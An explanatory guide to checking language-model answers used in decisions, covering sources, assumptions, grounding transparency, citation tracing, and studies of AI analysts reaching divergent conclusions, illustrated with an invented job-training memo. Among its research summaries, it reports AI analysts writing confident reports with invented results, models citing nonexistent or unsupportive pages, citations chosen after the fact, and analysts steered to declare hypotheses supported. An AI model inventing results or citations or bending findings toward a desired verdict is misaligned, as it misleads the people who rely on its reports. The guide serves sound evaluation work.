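# Evaluating language model outputs whose grounding and assumptions are unclear

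## What a reviewer needs to know about an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. People use these models to draft letters, write code, and work out which supplier to choose, which patients to call first or which public programme to keep. *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues) describes models entering workflows where they summarise a situation, propose an action and give a rationale, often when information is incomplete and time is short. Using an answer to inform a choice that a person or organisation will make is called decision support. The reviewer is the person who must judge, before the choice is made, whether the answer is good enough to act on.

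An answer is decision support if people use it to make a decision, whatever its form. Microsoft's guidance on which outputs to evaluate first includes meeting summaries that a team uses to decide its next actions. A summary that recommends nothing may still lead people to start the wrong work if it records a discussion as a settled decision.

A recommendation can read well but leave out most of what a reviewer would want to check, as an invented one-sentence example shows.

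### The training-scheme memo

A council funds job-training schemes if the earnings gain repays the cost within three years. An official asks a language model about one scheme, and the model writes a memo recommending that the council extend it because "participants earn 12% more, so it pays for itself in two years". Each place costs $6,000, and the 12% applies to baseline earnings of $25,000 a year.

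The arithmetic is right:

$$\text{years to repay} = \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{baseline earnings} \times \text{gain}} = \frac{6{,}000}{25{,}000 \times 0.12} = \frac{6{,}000}{3{,}000} = 2$$

Two years is inside the council's limit of three, so the advice seems to follow. But the memo leaves out four things.

1. The source of the 12%. The figure might come from an independent evaluation or from the training provider's own leaflet. It might also be a typical-looking number with no document behind it.
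2. The people with whom the memo compares the participants. They may earn 12% more than they did before the course, or 12% more than people who never applied. The council needs the difference between what participants earn and what the same people would have earned without the scheme. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, write $Y(0)$ for an outcome without the intervention. Nobody can observe $Y(0)$ for a person who took the course, so an evaluator has to estimate it, for instance from similar people who did not. Suppose the 12% is a rise since before the course, and similar people's pay rose 6% over the same period. The scheme then accounts for about $1,500 a year, and repayment takes four years.
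3. Whether the gain lasts. The memo's two years require the full $3,000 in both of them. If the gain halves each year, participants collect $3,000, then $1,500, then $750. That is $5,250 after three years, and the scheme fails the council's rule.
4. Why earnings count as the benefit. The council pays for the place and the participants receive the extra pay, so the scheme "pays for itself" only if their gain counts as repayment. The council's rule does count it. A council that wanted its own money back would look at tax receipts and spending on benefits instead, and one that cared most about steady work would measure that. The same substitution occurs elsewhere: Zhang and Coston cite a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending on patients as a stand-in for their need for care.

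### How a model comes to write such a sentence

The technical explanation for why the memo doesn't identify its sources begins with how developers build language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages. In pre-training, developers pass a huge amount of text through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, to reduce the network's errors. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer. They then combine it with other software, such as tools for web access, to make a product.

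What a model learns from text is therefore stored in its weights. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this parametric knowledge. A phrase about the returns to job training may reflect thousands of pages, and the weights contain no list of them. If the 12% came from the weights, neither the official nor the model can look up which pages it came from.

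The 12% figure could also have come from a retrieved document. Many systems first search a collection of documents and place the passages they find beside the user's question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The council's system might have found an evaluation of the scheme that contained the figure, but the memo would not necessarily mention it. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* that standard retrieval does not by itself produce references, so developers have to add a mechanism for them. A document's presence in the input also does not prove that the model used it. Augenstein notes that when a passage conflicts with what the model learned in training, the model may write the learned version.

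The figure could also be a tool result, which is the output of a program that the model can call, such as a database query or a calculator. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, the model writes a request to the tool, the tool's response is added to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again. This can repeat as many times as needed before the final reply. In the council's case, a query might have returned the average pay of past participants, and a calculator might have done the division.

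The model receives all this material as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and extends the sequence. One sentence of the memo can combine a number from a document, a phrase from learned text and a quotient from a calculator. The memo does not show which part came from which source unless somebody designed the system, or worded the request, to mark the sources.

The official usually sees only part of the record. According to OpenAI, users typically see their own messages and the model's replies, but they see messages to and from tools only in some cases. They may not know about instructions that OpenAI or an application's developer added. Some models also work through the problem in a hidden chain of thought before answering, which users see at most in summary. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software cuts part of it, and the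 user may not know which part remains. If the official pasted in the evaluation an hour earlier, they may be unable to tell whether it was still in the input when the model wrote the memo.

A citation helps a reviewer check whether a source supports a claim, but it does not show that the model got the claim from that source. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, distinguish the two because a cited passage may agree with a claim that the model produced from its weights. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then look for matching sources.

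This matters less to the council than it may sound, because a passage that supports the 12% figure does so whether or not the model used it to write the answer. The risk is that a search for pages that agree with 12% will tend to miss the evaluation that found 4%.

### Missing sources, missing reasoning, missing assumptions

An answer can lack sources, reasoning or stated assumptions. Each gap needs a different fix, so a reviewer who only calls the answer "unsupported" has not yet identified what is wrong with it.

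The reviewer can't work out the missing source of the 12% by thinking about it, and has to find a document or dataset, or ask for one. Reasoning means the steps that lead from the claims to the recommendation. The memo shows no calculation, but the reviewer can rebuild these steps, since anyone with the cost and the baseline can redo the division in a minute and compare the result with the three-year rule. Assumptions are harder to notice because leaving them out creates no visible gap. The sentence about two years reads as complete even though it doesn't mention how long the gain lasts. A reviewer finds that assumption only by asking what would have to be true for the sentence to hold.

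Fixing one omission can leave the others in place. A footnote citing an evaluation would show where the 12% came from but might not cover the second year. A full page of calculation would look thorough without showing where its starting number came from.

Intelligence agencies made similar distinctions for human analysts before language models were widely used. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to distinguish the information they rely on from their assumptions and their judgments. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions drawn from the information, the analysis and the assumptions. Some claims in the memo are hard to sort this way. "It pays for itself in two years" is plainly a judgment, but "Participants earn 12% more" could be a measurement,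 a supposition or a conclusion from other figures, and the wording would be the same in each case.

For reviewing a model's answer, it is more useful to define an assumption slightly more widely, as anything the answer takes as true without supporting it, whether stated or not. The 12% figure is then a stated assumption until somebody supports it. The answer also assumes, without stating it, that the gain persists.

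Assumptions often enter because the request left something open. OpenAI's document lists several acceptable responses to an incomplete request, including asking a question, stating an assumption and answering on an informed guess. In one example, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The preferred reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, names the state, and invites a correction if the user meant a different Rochester. The user can see the guess and easily correct it. The council's memo contains similar guesses about the comparison and the second year, but readers can't see that they are guesses and so don't know to correct them.

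An answer rests on more assumptions than a reviewer can check, so the reviewer should look for the decisive assumptions, those whose falsity would change the recommendation. Similarly, under ODNI's directive, analysts should state an assumption when it is the "linchpin of an argument" or bridges a key gap in the information, and should explain how their judgment would be affected if the assumption proved wrong.

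The memo's figures allow an exact test. To repay $6,000 within three years, a steady gain must reach $2,000 a year, which is 8% of $25,000. The 12% could therefore be wrong by a good margin without affecting the advice. At 9%, the scheme would repay its cost in two years and eight months, so the memo's "two years" would be false, but extending the scheme would still satisfy the rule. The exact baseline also matters little. If it were $22,000 instead of $25,000, a 12% gain would repay the cost in under two years and four months. The recommendation would fail if the true gain were below 8%, or if a 12% gain disappeared after a year. Which figures are decisive also depends on the council's rule. If the limit were two years instead of three, a 12% gain would only just meet it, and the exact baseline would become decisive too.

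### True, grounded, and open about its grounding

If the official asks whether the 12% is "right", the question could be about at least three properties, which are truth, grounding and grounding transparency. The claim is true if participants do earn 12% more. Grounding is the support that sources or data give to the claims in an answer. Grounding transparency is how clearly an answer shows its sources, assumptions and the basis of its claims, whether or not the claims are true.

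For the link between a claim and a source, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, offer a test that anyone can apply. Take a source P and a statement s, and ask whether an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". One of their examples is a short biography that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. According to that passage Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the passage never mentions his age, because a reader can work it out from the dates. The test deliberately leaves aside whether the source is correct. (Support also comes in kinds and degrees that a yes-or-no test does not capture.)

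Grounding transparency is a property of the answer's text. Nias and colleagues ask reviewers to rate how clearly a response indicates "sources, assumptions, or the basis for its claims", from 1 (no grounding cues) to 5 (explicit and transparent grounding). Reviewers may give different scores, and statistics can measure how far they agree.

The three properties come apart easily. Each row below describes a different history for the 12%.

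| What lies behind the 12% | True? | Grounded? | Basis shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants do earn 12% more, but nobody has measured it. The model wrote a typical figure, and the memo gives no source. | Yes | No | No |
| A sound evaluation found 12% and the model drew on it. The memo does not mention the evaluation. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The memo cites an evaluation that reports 12%. The evaluators mistyped 2%. | No | Yes | Yes |
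| The memo describes the 12% as a guess with no data behind it. The real figure is 5%. | No | No | Yes |

The lucky guess and the unmentioned evaluation produce identical memos, so a reviewer who has only the text cannot tell them apart. This is the practical reason to ask a model to show the basis for its answers even when they are usually right. With the mistyped evaluation, a reviewer who follows the citation will find the 12% in the cited place, and will catch the error only by examining the evaluation itself. The admitted guess is wrong and unsupported, but it may serve the council better than the lucky guess because the official knows to look for data before spending any money.

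An answer can also look more transparent than it is. A memo might cite an evaluation that does not exist, or a real one that never mentions earnings. Nias and colleagues ask their reviewers to judge how a decision-maker would be likely to interpret the response, so a citation that looks sound but doesn't support the claim could earn a high score. Reviewers can detect such a citation only by looking up the source.

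All of this applies to each claim separately. A genuine evaluation might support the 12% only for the first six months after the course. The memo could cite it accurately, but the two-year repayment would still depend on eighteen months of earnings that nobody had measured.

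## Why unclear answers are hard to check and when the gap matters

In their rating study, Nias and colleagues at Howard University claim that answers with unclear grounding are both the hardest to check and the most consequential. These are two claims that need separate tests, one about the reviewer's work and one about the decision. Missing grounding usually makes a claim harder to check, but the gap matters only if the decision depends on what is missing.

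### What makes checking hard

If the council's memo cited page 14 of an evaluation, the reviewer could finish the check by comparing that page with the memo. Without a citation, the reviewer has to search, and finding nothing would reveal little, since the evaluation might not exist or might be in the training provider's files. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 researchers to think aloud while they used AI tools to explore literature, summarise it and develop ideas. The researchers had trouble establishing where material came from because they could not see how the tools retrieved and assembled it.

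When an assumption is missing, the reviewer doesn't know what to search for, and there may be many candidates. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had an AI agent list the analytical choices open to the researchers in ten studies from a management journal. The agent listed between 10 and 28 decisions per paper, with 138 to 266 options among them.

Testing each assumption alone may not be enough either. Suppose the true earnings gain from the council's scheme is 9% instead of 12%. Participants then collect $6,750 over three years, which still covers the $6,000 cost. Suppose instead that the gain starts at 12% but shrinks by a fifth each year. They collect $7,320, which also covers the cost. If both are true, they collect only $5,490, which doesn't. Ten yes-or-no assumptions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, more than any reviewer will try.

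People often trust a source they can't inspect because it was right before. That works for weather forecasts, which can be checked the next day. But the council will wait three years to learn what participants earned, and it will never learn what they would have earned without the course. If it rejects the scheme, it won't learn what they would have earned with the course either.

A model's prose can also make its answers hard to check. A colleague's draft often shows where the colleague was unsure, through a hedge or a gap in the text, but a model can write a guessed figure and a calculated one in the same confident tone. Gautam and colleagues found that this tone made it harder for researchers to tell which outputs needed the most scrutiny. Their study was small and concerned early-stage research, but the problem doesn't seem specific to that setting.

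For these reasons, a claim is harder to check without its source, but unsourced answers aren't necessarily the hardest to check. Anyone can redo the memo's division without a source, and a programmer can test code by running it.

Even well-documented claims can take a lot of work to check. The ten studies that Gao and Xiao examined came with their data, and AI agents reproduced the main result of every one. Yet in five of them, the data did not support an explicit claim in the text about a specific analytical choice. One paper states that a different way of calculating the margin of error does not change the results. When the agents tried it, every headline result lost statistical significance. The claim was clear, but a reader would have had to rerun the analysis to find the error.

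### When a gap changes the decision

The council's memo can illustrate each combination of difficulty and consequence. Suppose it also cites the contract for the price of a place, takes baseline earnings from application forms, and attributes the higher pay to interview practice.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisive** | The price of a place. The reviewer can open the contract. If $6,000 buys only the first of two terms, the full cost is $12,000 and repayment takes four years. | What participants would have earned without the course. Nobody can observe it. If similar people's pay rose 6% anyway, repayment takes four years. |
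| **Not decisive** | Baseline earnings. The reviewer can look at the forms. A figure of $22,000 instead of $25,000 leaves the advice unchanged. | Why the course raises pay. Contacts with employers might explain it better than interview practice, but the council's rule counts the gain either way. |

The price is a well-sourced claim, and it is as consequential as the unobservable earnings. An error in either one would lead the council to extend a scheme that takes four years to repay. What the citation changes is the chance that somebody catches the error in time. A simple formula keeps these things apart:

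$$\text{expected loss} = p \times m \times L$$

Here $p is the chance that a claim is wrong enough to change the right decision, $m$ is the chance that the reviewer misses the error, and $L$ is the loss from the wrong decision. Unclear grounding mainly raises $m$ and does not affect $L$.

Suppose a wrong decision would waste $300,000. If the price has a 2% chance of being badly wrong and the reviewer would miss the error 10% of the time, the expected loss is $600. If the earnings comparison has a 30% chance of being badly wrong and the reviewer would miss the error 80% of the time, the expected loss is $72,000. The figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer should spend more time on the earnings comparison than on the price, at least before considering the effort each check takes.

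Unstated choices may still tend to be the consequential ones in practice. Gao and Xiao offer some evidence for this. They looked up what each published text said about the choices most able to overturn its conclusion, and many got little or no discussion. When authors did identify an important choice and argue for it, the choice often held up. A plausible reason is that writers defend the choices they expect readers to attack and pass over the ones that look routine.

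But the search began with the decisive choices and worked back to the text. This can show that decisive choices are often unstated, but not that unstated choices are usually decisive, because it doesn't count the unstated choices that made no difference. With more than a hundred options per paper, there were probably many. Also, only five of the ten papers were drawn at random. Gao and Xiao picked three others while building their system and chose the last two for their field.

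### Same data, same question, opposite conclusions

Experiments that keep everything else the same give more direct evidence that a hidden choice can be decisive. In an earlier project, 29 teams of human researchers used the same soccer data to test whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a similar experiment with AI analysts, which are language models that can write and run code and go from raw data to a written report without help.

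There were three tasks, and every analyst on a task received the same data, hypothesis and target quantity, called the estimand. Fixing the estimand matters because two analysts who measure different things haven't really disagreed.

| Data | Hypothesis | Choice that separated sceptical from confirmation-seeking analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Red cards in soccer | Referees give more red cards to dark-skinned than to light-skinned players | Whether the margin of error allowed for repeated observations of the same player |
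| A randomised trial of AI help for programmers | AI assistance increases the time that coding tasks take | Whether the analyst removed unusually extreme times |
| US national election surveys | People who watch more national TV news hold policy positions closer to their stated ideology | Whether the analyst weighted the answers to reflect how the survey chose its respondents |

Bertran and colleagues used two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. They also varied the instructions, using five versions that they call personas. One was neutral, one expressed doubt about the hypothesis and one expressed confidence in it. The other two asked for the strongest defensible case for it, and the more forceful of these made that the analyst's overriding goal. The experiment produced 4,946 runs.

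Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analyst models, then screened the runs as an auditor. It read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, and scored it on 13 criteria, such as whether the analysis respected the study's design. An auditor was clearly needed because, in pilot runs, some analysts could not open the data file and wrote confident reports with invented results. Two researchers checked a sample of the auditor's work by hand and found no disagreement large enough to change their conclusions.

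The screening left 3,303 runs, or 67%. It removed more than half of the runs with confirmation-seeking instructions and between 21% and 23% of the others. Exclusion rates also varied by model, from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for Qwen3 Coder.

The approved runs still varied widely. On the election surveys, the estimated effect of TV news ranged from negative to positive. The share of analysts who judged the hypothesis supported also varied with their instructions. The gap between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions was 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 points on the programming trial, with soccer in between. Changing the model also shifted the results. The auditor did remove some of the more aggressive searching, since the statistical results differed more between instructions before screening than after it.

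The 34 to 66 points measure how far someone can push an analyst. Few officials would write instructions like the harshest ones, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the results of two ordinary requests would differ. Still, a decision-maker who receives the finished report doesn't normally see the instructions, and the harshest prompt told the analyst not to mention that the exercise was a stress test. The reports did have to document their methods, so a careful reader could learn that an analyst had ignored the survey weights, but not that analysts who used them tended to reach a different verdict.

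All four models date from 2025. Newer models probably fail fewer audits, but there is less reason to expect the remaining spread to disappear, because it doesn't come from obvious mistakes and competent people produce it too. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five researchers independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies, and 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance. Most reanalyses still confirmed the main claim, according to the Max Planck Society's *Same Data, Different Results*, so the conclusion often holds even when the number changes.

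Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team that had analyzed soccer data, and let them settle whatever the document left open. The analysts made different choices, but their estimates clustered around the team's original estimate. Those gaps in the document belong in the bottom row of the two-by-two table.

### Choices that a fixed list misses

Comparing hundreds of analyses requires listing the choices made in each. Bertran and colleagues sorted choices into categories prepared in advance, but about a third of the 1,120 items extracted from one set of soccer runs fitted none of them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) builds its list from the analyses instead.

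The analysis covered 204 of the soccer runs, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scripts from 19 of the original human teams. Language models split each script into decisions, then grouped decisions that did the same thing under different wording into a single option. If the models judged that one competent analyst couldn't do two rival options in the same script, they assigned both to the same fork, a point where an analyst has to choose. The 3,946 decisions yielded 777 options and 317 forks.

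Sixty percent of the most frequently visited decision points had no counterpart in the earlier study's curated list, and more than half of the analyses had passed through several of these missing points. One kind of missing choice was a search through alternative models outside the delivered code. A reader of the final script would see one model and not know how many others the analyst had tried.

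Balaji and colleagues also measured how much a reader can learn from the written report. From the prose alone, their system recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. Between 7% and 9% of decisions were silent, meaning that no sentence in the report referred to them. This range is shaky, because the figure roughly doubled in one comparison when they switched the model that read the reports.

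The count of 317 shouldn't worry a reviewer too much. Repeating the grouping step on identical input produced between about 281 and 317 forks, and most of the variation came from choices that very few analysts faced. Only 17 forks were both common and contested. Among the forks tested, the method for calculating the margin of error had the strongest association with whether an analyst declared the hypothesis supported. This is only an association because the choices weren't assigned at random, and the case study covers one dataset and one AI model. Still, the case study gives a reason not to treat a standard checklist as complete, since a reviewer who used only the earlier list would have missed choices that most of the analysts had made.

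### Why other studies find AI analysts consistent

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, report much more agreement. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents tried many methods, but their estimates mostly resembled those of human teams who had worked on the same question. For Claude Code, 77% of estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 61% for Codex and 59% for a sample of 20 human teams. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support barely changed the average estimate.

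On nearly the same question, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that agents with a pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while agents with an anti-immigration persona tended to report the reverse. The gap between their results was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views. Yet across four research questions, 86% of the agents' 160 reported analyses passed an AI review for major errors. Human reviewers checked a sample of 40 and approved 31 by majority.

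The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then picked one to report. Agents with opposing personas started with nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked a model to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models that an agent ran, which removes the effect of that final choice. They also compared an anti-immigration belief with no stated belief, a narrower contrast than anti-immigration against pro-immigration. The experiments also used different versions of the agents, and it isn't possible to tell how much each difference contributed.

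The choice of model matters because the available models gave conflicting results. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 models that passed review, and the direction of the effect depended most on how immigration was measured. Models that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to show a negative effect on support for welfare, while models that used the number arriving tended to show a positive one. The summary "immigration reduces support for welfare" leaves out which measure was used.

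Consistent estimates also do not guarantee consistent conclusions. In another test, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates changed little, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Codex's share rose only from 15% to 25%. The researchers traced Claude Code's change mostly to runs that never stated a rule for turning a set of estimates into a verdict. At least 10 of the 12 such runs declared support under the new instruction, compared with 2 of 9 under the ordinary one. The missing assumption was the standard of proof, and a person who read only the conclusion would have seen the part of the analysis that changed most.

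An ambiguous term in the question can also lead to conflicting answers. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents a decade of trading data for one large US stock fund and asked about six trends. They later gave 35 Codex agents the same task. Where a term had one clear meaning, the two groups agreed almost exactly. For example, both groups' median estimate was that the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, fell by 6.2% a year. But "volume" can mean either dollars or shares traded. Claude agents that counted dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both answers can be right, because a rising share price can increase the dollars traded even as the number of shares traded falls.

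The spread barely changed when the agents reviewed each other's work. Seeing the five top-rated reports led most of them to switch measures, but in opposite directions. Of the agents who had counted dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those who had counted shares switched to dollars.

AI analysts also don't necessarily cover the range of methods that people would use. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, had AI models repeat the 164-team finance experiment that inspired Gao and Xiao's, and the distribution of results differed from the human teams'. None of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents used a particular method that 58% of the human teams had used, although the agents' instructions may have steered them away from it.

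*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) argues that a conclusion from a single run may not be enough to rely on. Asking more than once is an obvious precaution, but it exposes a decisive choice only if the runs differ on it. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares. Someone who asked Codex about volume a few times would probably have got closely matching answers and no sign that measuring it in dollars reverses the trend.

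## Tracing claims back to sources

Asking a model the same question several times won't show the council whether any source supports the model's 12% figure. Someone has to trace the figure to a document and read the passage, which takes five steps.

1. Split the answer into separate claims. "Participants earn 12% more, so it pays for itself in two years" contains a measurement and a conclusion, and a source could support the first without supporting the second.
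2. Mark the claims that need support. Headings, restatements of the request and sums that anyone can redo don't need a source, but the numbers that go into a sum do.
3. Find the passage that the answer cites for each claim. If it cites nothing, search for one.
4. Judge whether the passage supports all of the claim, part of it or none of it, and note any passage that contradicts it.
5. Record the kind of support, such as a quotation or an inference, and whether the source came from the answer or from the reviewer's own search.

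The first step, dividing the output into statements, takes judgement because it is rarely obvious what counts as a single statement, as Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) note in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*. If a piece is too large, a citation for one part can hide the lack of support for the rest, while pieces that are too small lose their meaning. For example, nobody can check "two years" without knowing the cost and the gain. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a tool for matching answers to evidence, keeps sentences whole because splitting them can introduce errors. A sensible compromise is to split a sentence only when its parts need different evidence, as they do in the council's memo.

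The reviewer also has to decide which sentences each citation covers. If a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, the report-reading software in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) would apply the citation to all four. A stricter reader would apply it only to the last sentence and count the other three as uncited. Either rule is defensible, but they can produce very different scores, so reviewers should agree on one before they start.

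### Following a citation

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten commercial systems gave when answering research questions. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open, and between 3% and 13% had probably never existed.

When a link is broken, a reviewer can look it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to check whether the page ever existed. A saved copy proves that it did and often lets the reviewer read it. A missing copy suggests that the model made the address up, though the archive is incomplete. Researchers who ran this check found no saved copies for the broken links from four of OpenAI's search models. They found copies for about two-thirds of the broken links from the company's deep research agent, which searches in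 many steps and writes a long report, so the agent had probably found real pages that later disappeared.

Software can largely fix the problem of dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. But a working link shows only that the page exists. Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC ran 14 models on research questions and tested whether each cited page opened, was about the right subject, and supported the stated facts.

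| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Of the 11 commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support score and GPT-5 Mini had the lowest. A reader who checks only that each link opens a page on the right subject would miss most of the faulty citations.

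The exact percentages are uncertain. A language model judged the support, and it failed a claim when it could not determine whether the page supported it, as well as when the page contradicted it. The rule that applies one citation to several sentences may also have lowered the scores by testing pages against sentences they were not cited to support. The researchers checked only 50 to 100 of the model's judgments by hand.

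A related experiment suggests that reports based on more searching need more checking. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their search tools, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while nearly all the links still opened and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they combine many sources, but they didn't test that explanation, and two models are too few to show that the pattern is general.

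### When the answer cites nothing

A missing citation can mean that the model invented the claim, or that it had a source but dropped the reference. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies research systems in which one language model searches, another writes notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. It traces sentences with missing or inadequate citations back through the system's records to where the problem began.

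In Nvidia's AI-Q, about 31% of these errors were statements that the material the model had didn't support. In the rest, the material supported the statement, but the citation had been lost, was incomplete or was never in the notes. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the errors were unsupported statements, and a common one was a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. A search for the missing source is therefore much more likely to succeed with some systems than with others.

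The reviewer should start with whatever the official gave the model, then check any available records of the system's searches before searching more widely. The search terms should name the subject, such as "earnings after job training", but leave out the 12% so that contrary results can also turn up. If the reviewer finds nothing, they should record "no support found" rather than "false", and note where they looked.

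A reviewer who finds a supporting passage should keep looking for contradicting ones. Chu and colleagues asked 30 people to decide whether sentences from AI answers were fit to include as they stood. Some sentences had evidence both for and against them, so the correct decision was to leave them out. People made that decision 28% of the time with no highlighting, 23% when only the supporting passages were highlighted, and 52% when the contradicting passages were highlighted too. Highlighting the supporting evidence alone didn't measurably help. The highlights came from careful human annotation, and a real tool would make mistakes.

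A source that the reviewer finds afterwards doesn't show what the model relied on, and the model's own citation is weak evidence of that too. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a model five passages and asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

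The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets with Wikipedia passages, and for 3% on a set with passages from the wider web. Further training that rewarded correct answers didn't make the citations more faithful. All the models were small, so the rates may not apply to commercial assistants. Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they used a much larger model and counted somewhat differently.

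If the reviewer later finds an evaluation that reports the 12%, the council can use that figure. But finding it is no reason to trust the memo's other uncited numbers, because the model may have produced the 12% without ever having had access to the evaluation.

### Kinds of support

Suppose the evaluation contains this passage: "Twelve months after the course, the 400 participants earned $28,000 a year on average. Similar people who did not take it earned $25,000." A reviewer could mark any of the statements below as supported, but they need different checks.

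| Kind of support | Statement in the answer | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "the 400 participants earned $28,000 a year on average" | Whether the wording is exact and the surrounding text changes its meaning |
| Paraphrase | A year later, participants' average annual pay was $28,000. | Whether the new words mean the same |
| Deduction | Participants earned 12% more than similar people. | The arithmetic: 3,000 ÷ 25,000 |
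| Induction | Next year's participants will earn about 12% more too. | Whether next year's participants and jobs resemble these |
| Deduction subject to assumptions | The scheme repays its $6,000 cost in two years. | Whether the $3,000 gain lasts for both years |

The five kinds come from Sarkar and colleagues, who argue that sorting answers into "supported" and "unsupported" is too coarse. They gave four commercial systems a short report on an invented company and asked for its revenue. The report put total revenue at $847.2 million, and it supported all four answers. One system repeated the figure, one quoted the words around it, and one rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, and only this answer relied on an assumption that the user meant total revenue.

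A "supported" label can discourage checking, because a reviewer who finds the $3,000 gain in the evaluation may approve the sentence about two years. Recording the support as a deduction subject to assumptions makes it easier to notice that the second year is missing.

Sarkar and colleagues have proposed these categories but haven't yet tested whether people can apply them consistently. They also acknowledge that almost any inference depends on some unspoken premise. If a text states that a cat sat on a mat, the conclusion that an animal sat there assumes that cats are animals. A reviewer who recorded every such premise would put nearly everything in the last category, so it makes sense to record only decisive premises that someone might reasonably doubt.

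### Working out a score

Suppose a longer version of the memo makes 20 claims that need support. Twelve of them have one citation each, and when the reviewer reads the cited sources, nine of the 12 citations support their claims.

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{9}{12} = 75\% \qquad \text{citation recall} = \frac{9}{20} = 45\%$$

Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the claims they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of the answer's claims that its citations support. If someone reports only that "75% of citations were accurate", the council won't learn that the citations support only 45% of the answer's claims. The other 11 claims may still be true, but eight have no citation and three have one that doesn't support them.

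Real systems show a similar gap. Hirsch and colleagues measured 87.6% precision and 64.5% recall for AI-Q on 50 research questions. On a set of 20 questions, its recall was 58.7%, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. All three were among the leading open-source research systems at the time. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original documents, so its low recall doesn't mean that it invented most of its claims. Readers would still need access to those notes to check the claims that cite them.

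Partial support lowers both precision and recall. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) counts full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. If four of the memo's nine good citations support only part of their claims, the total falls from 9 to 7. Precision is then 58% and recall 35%.

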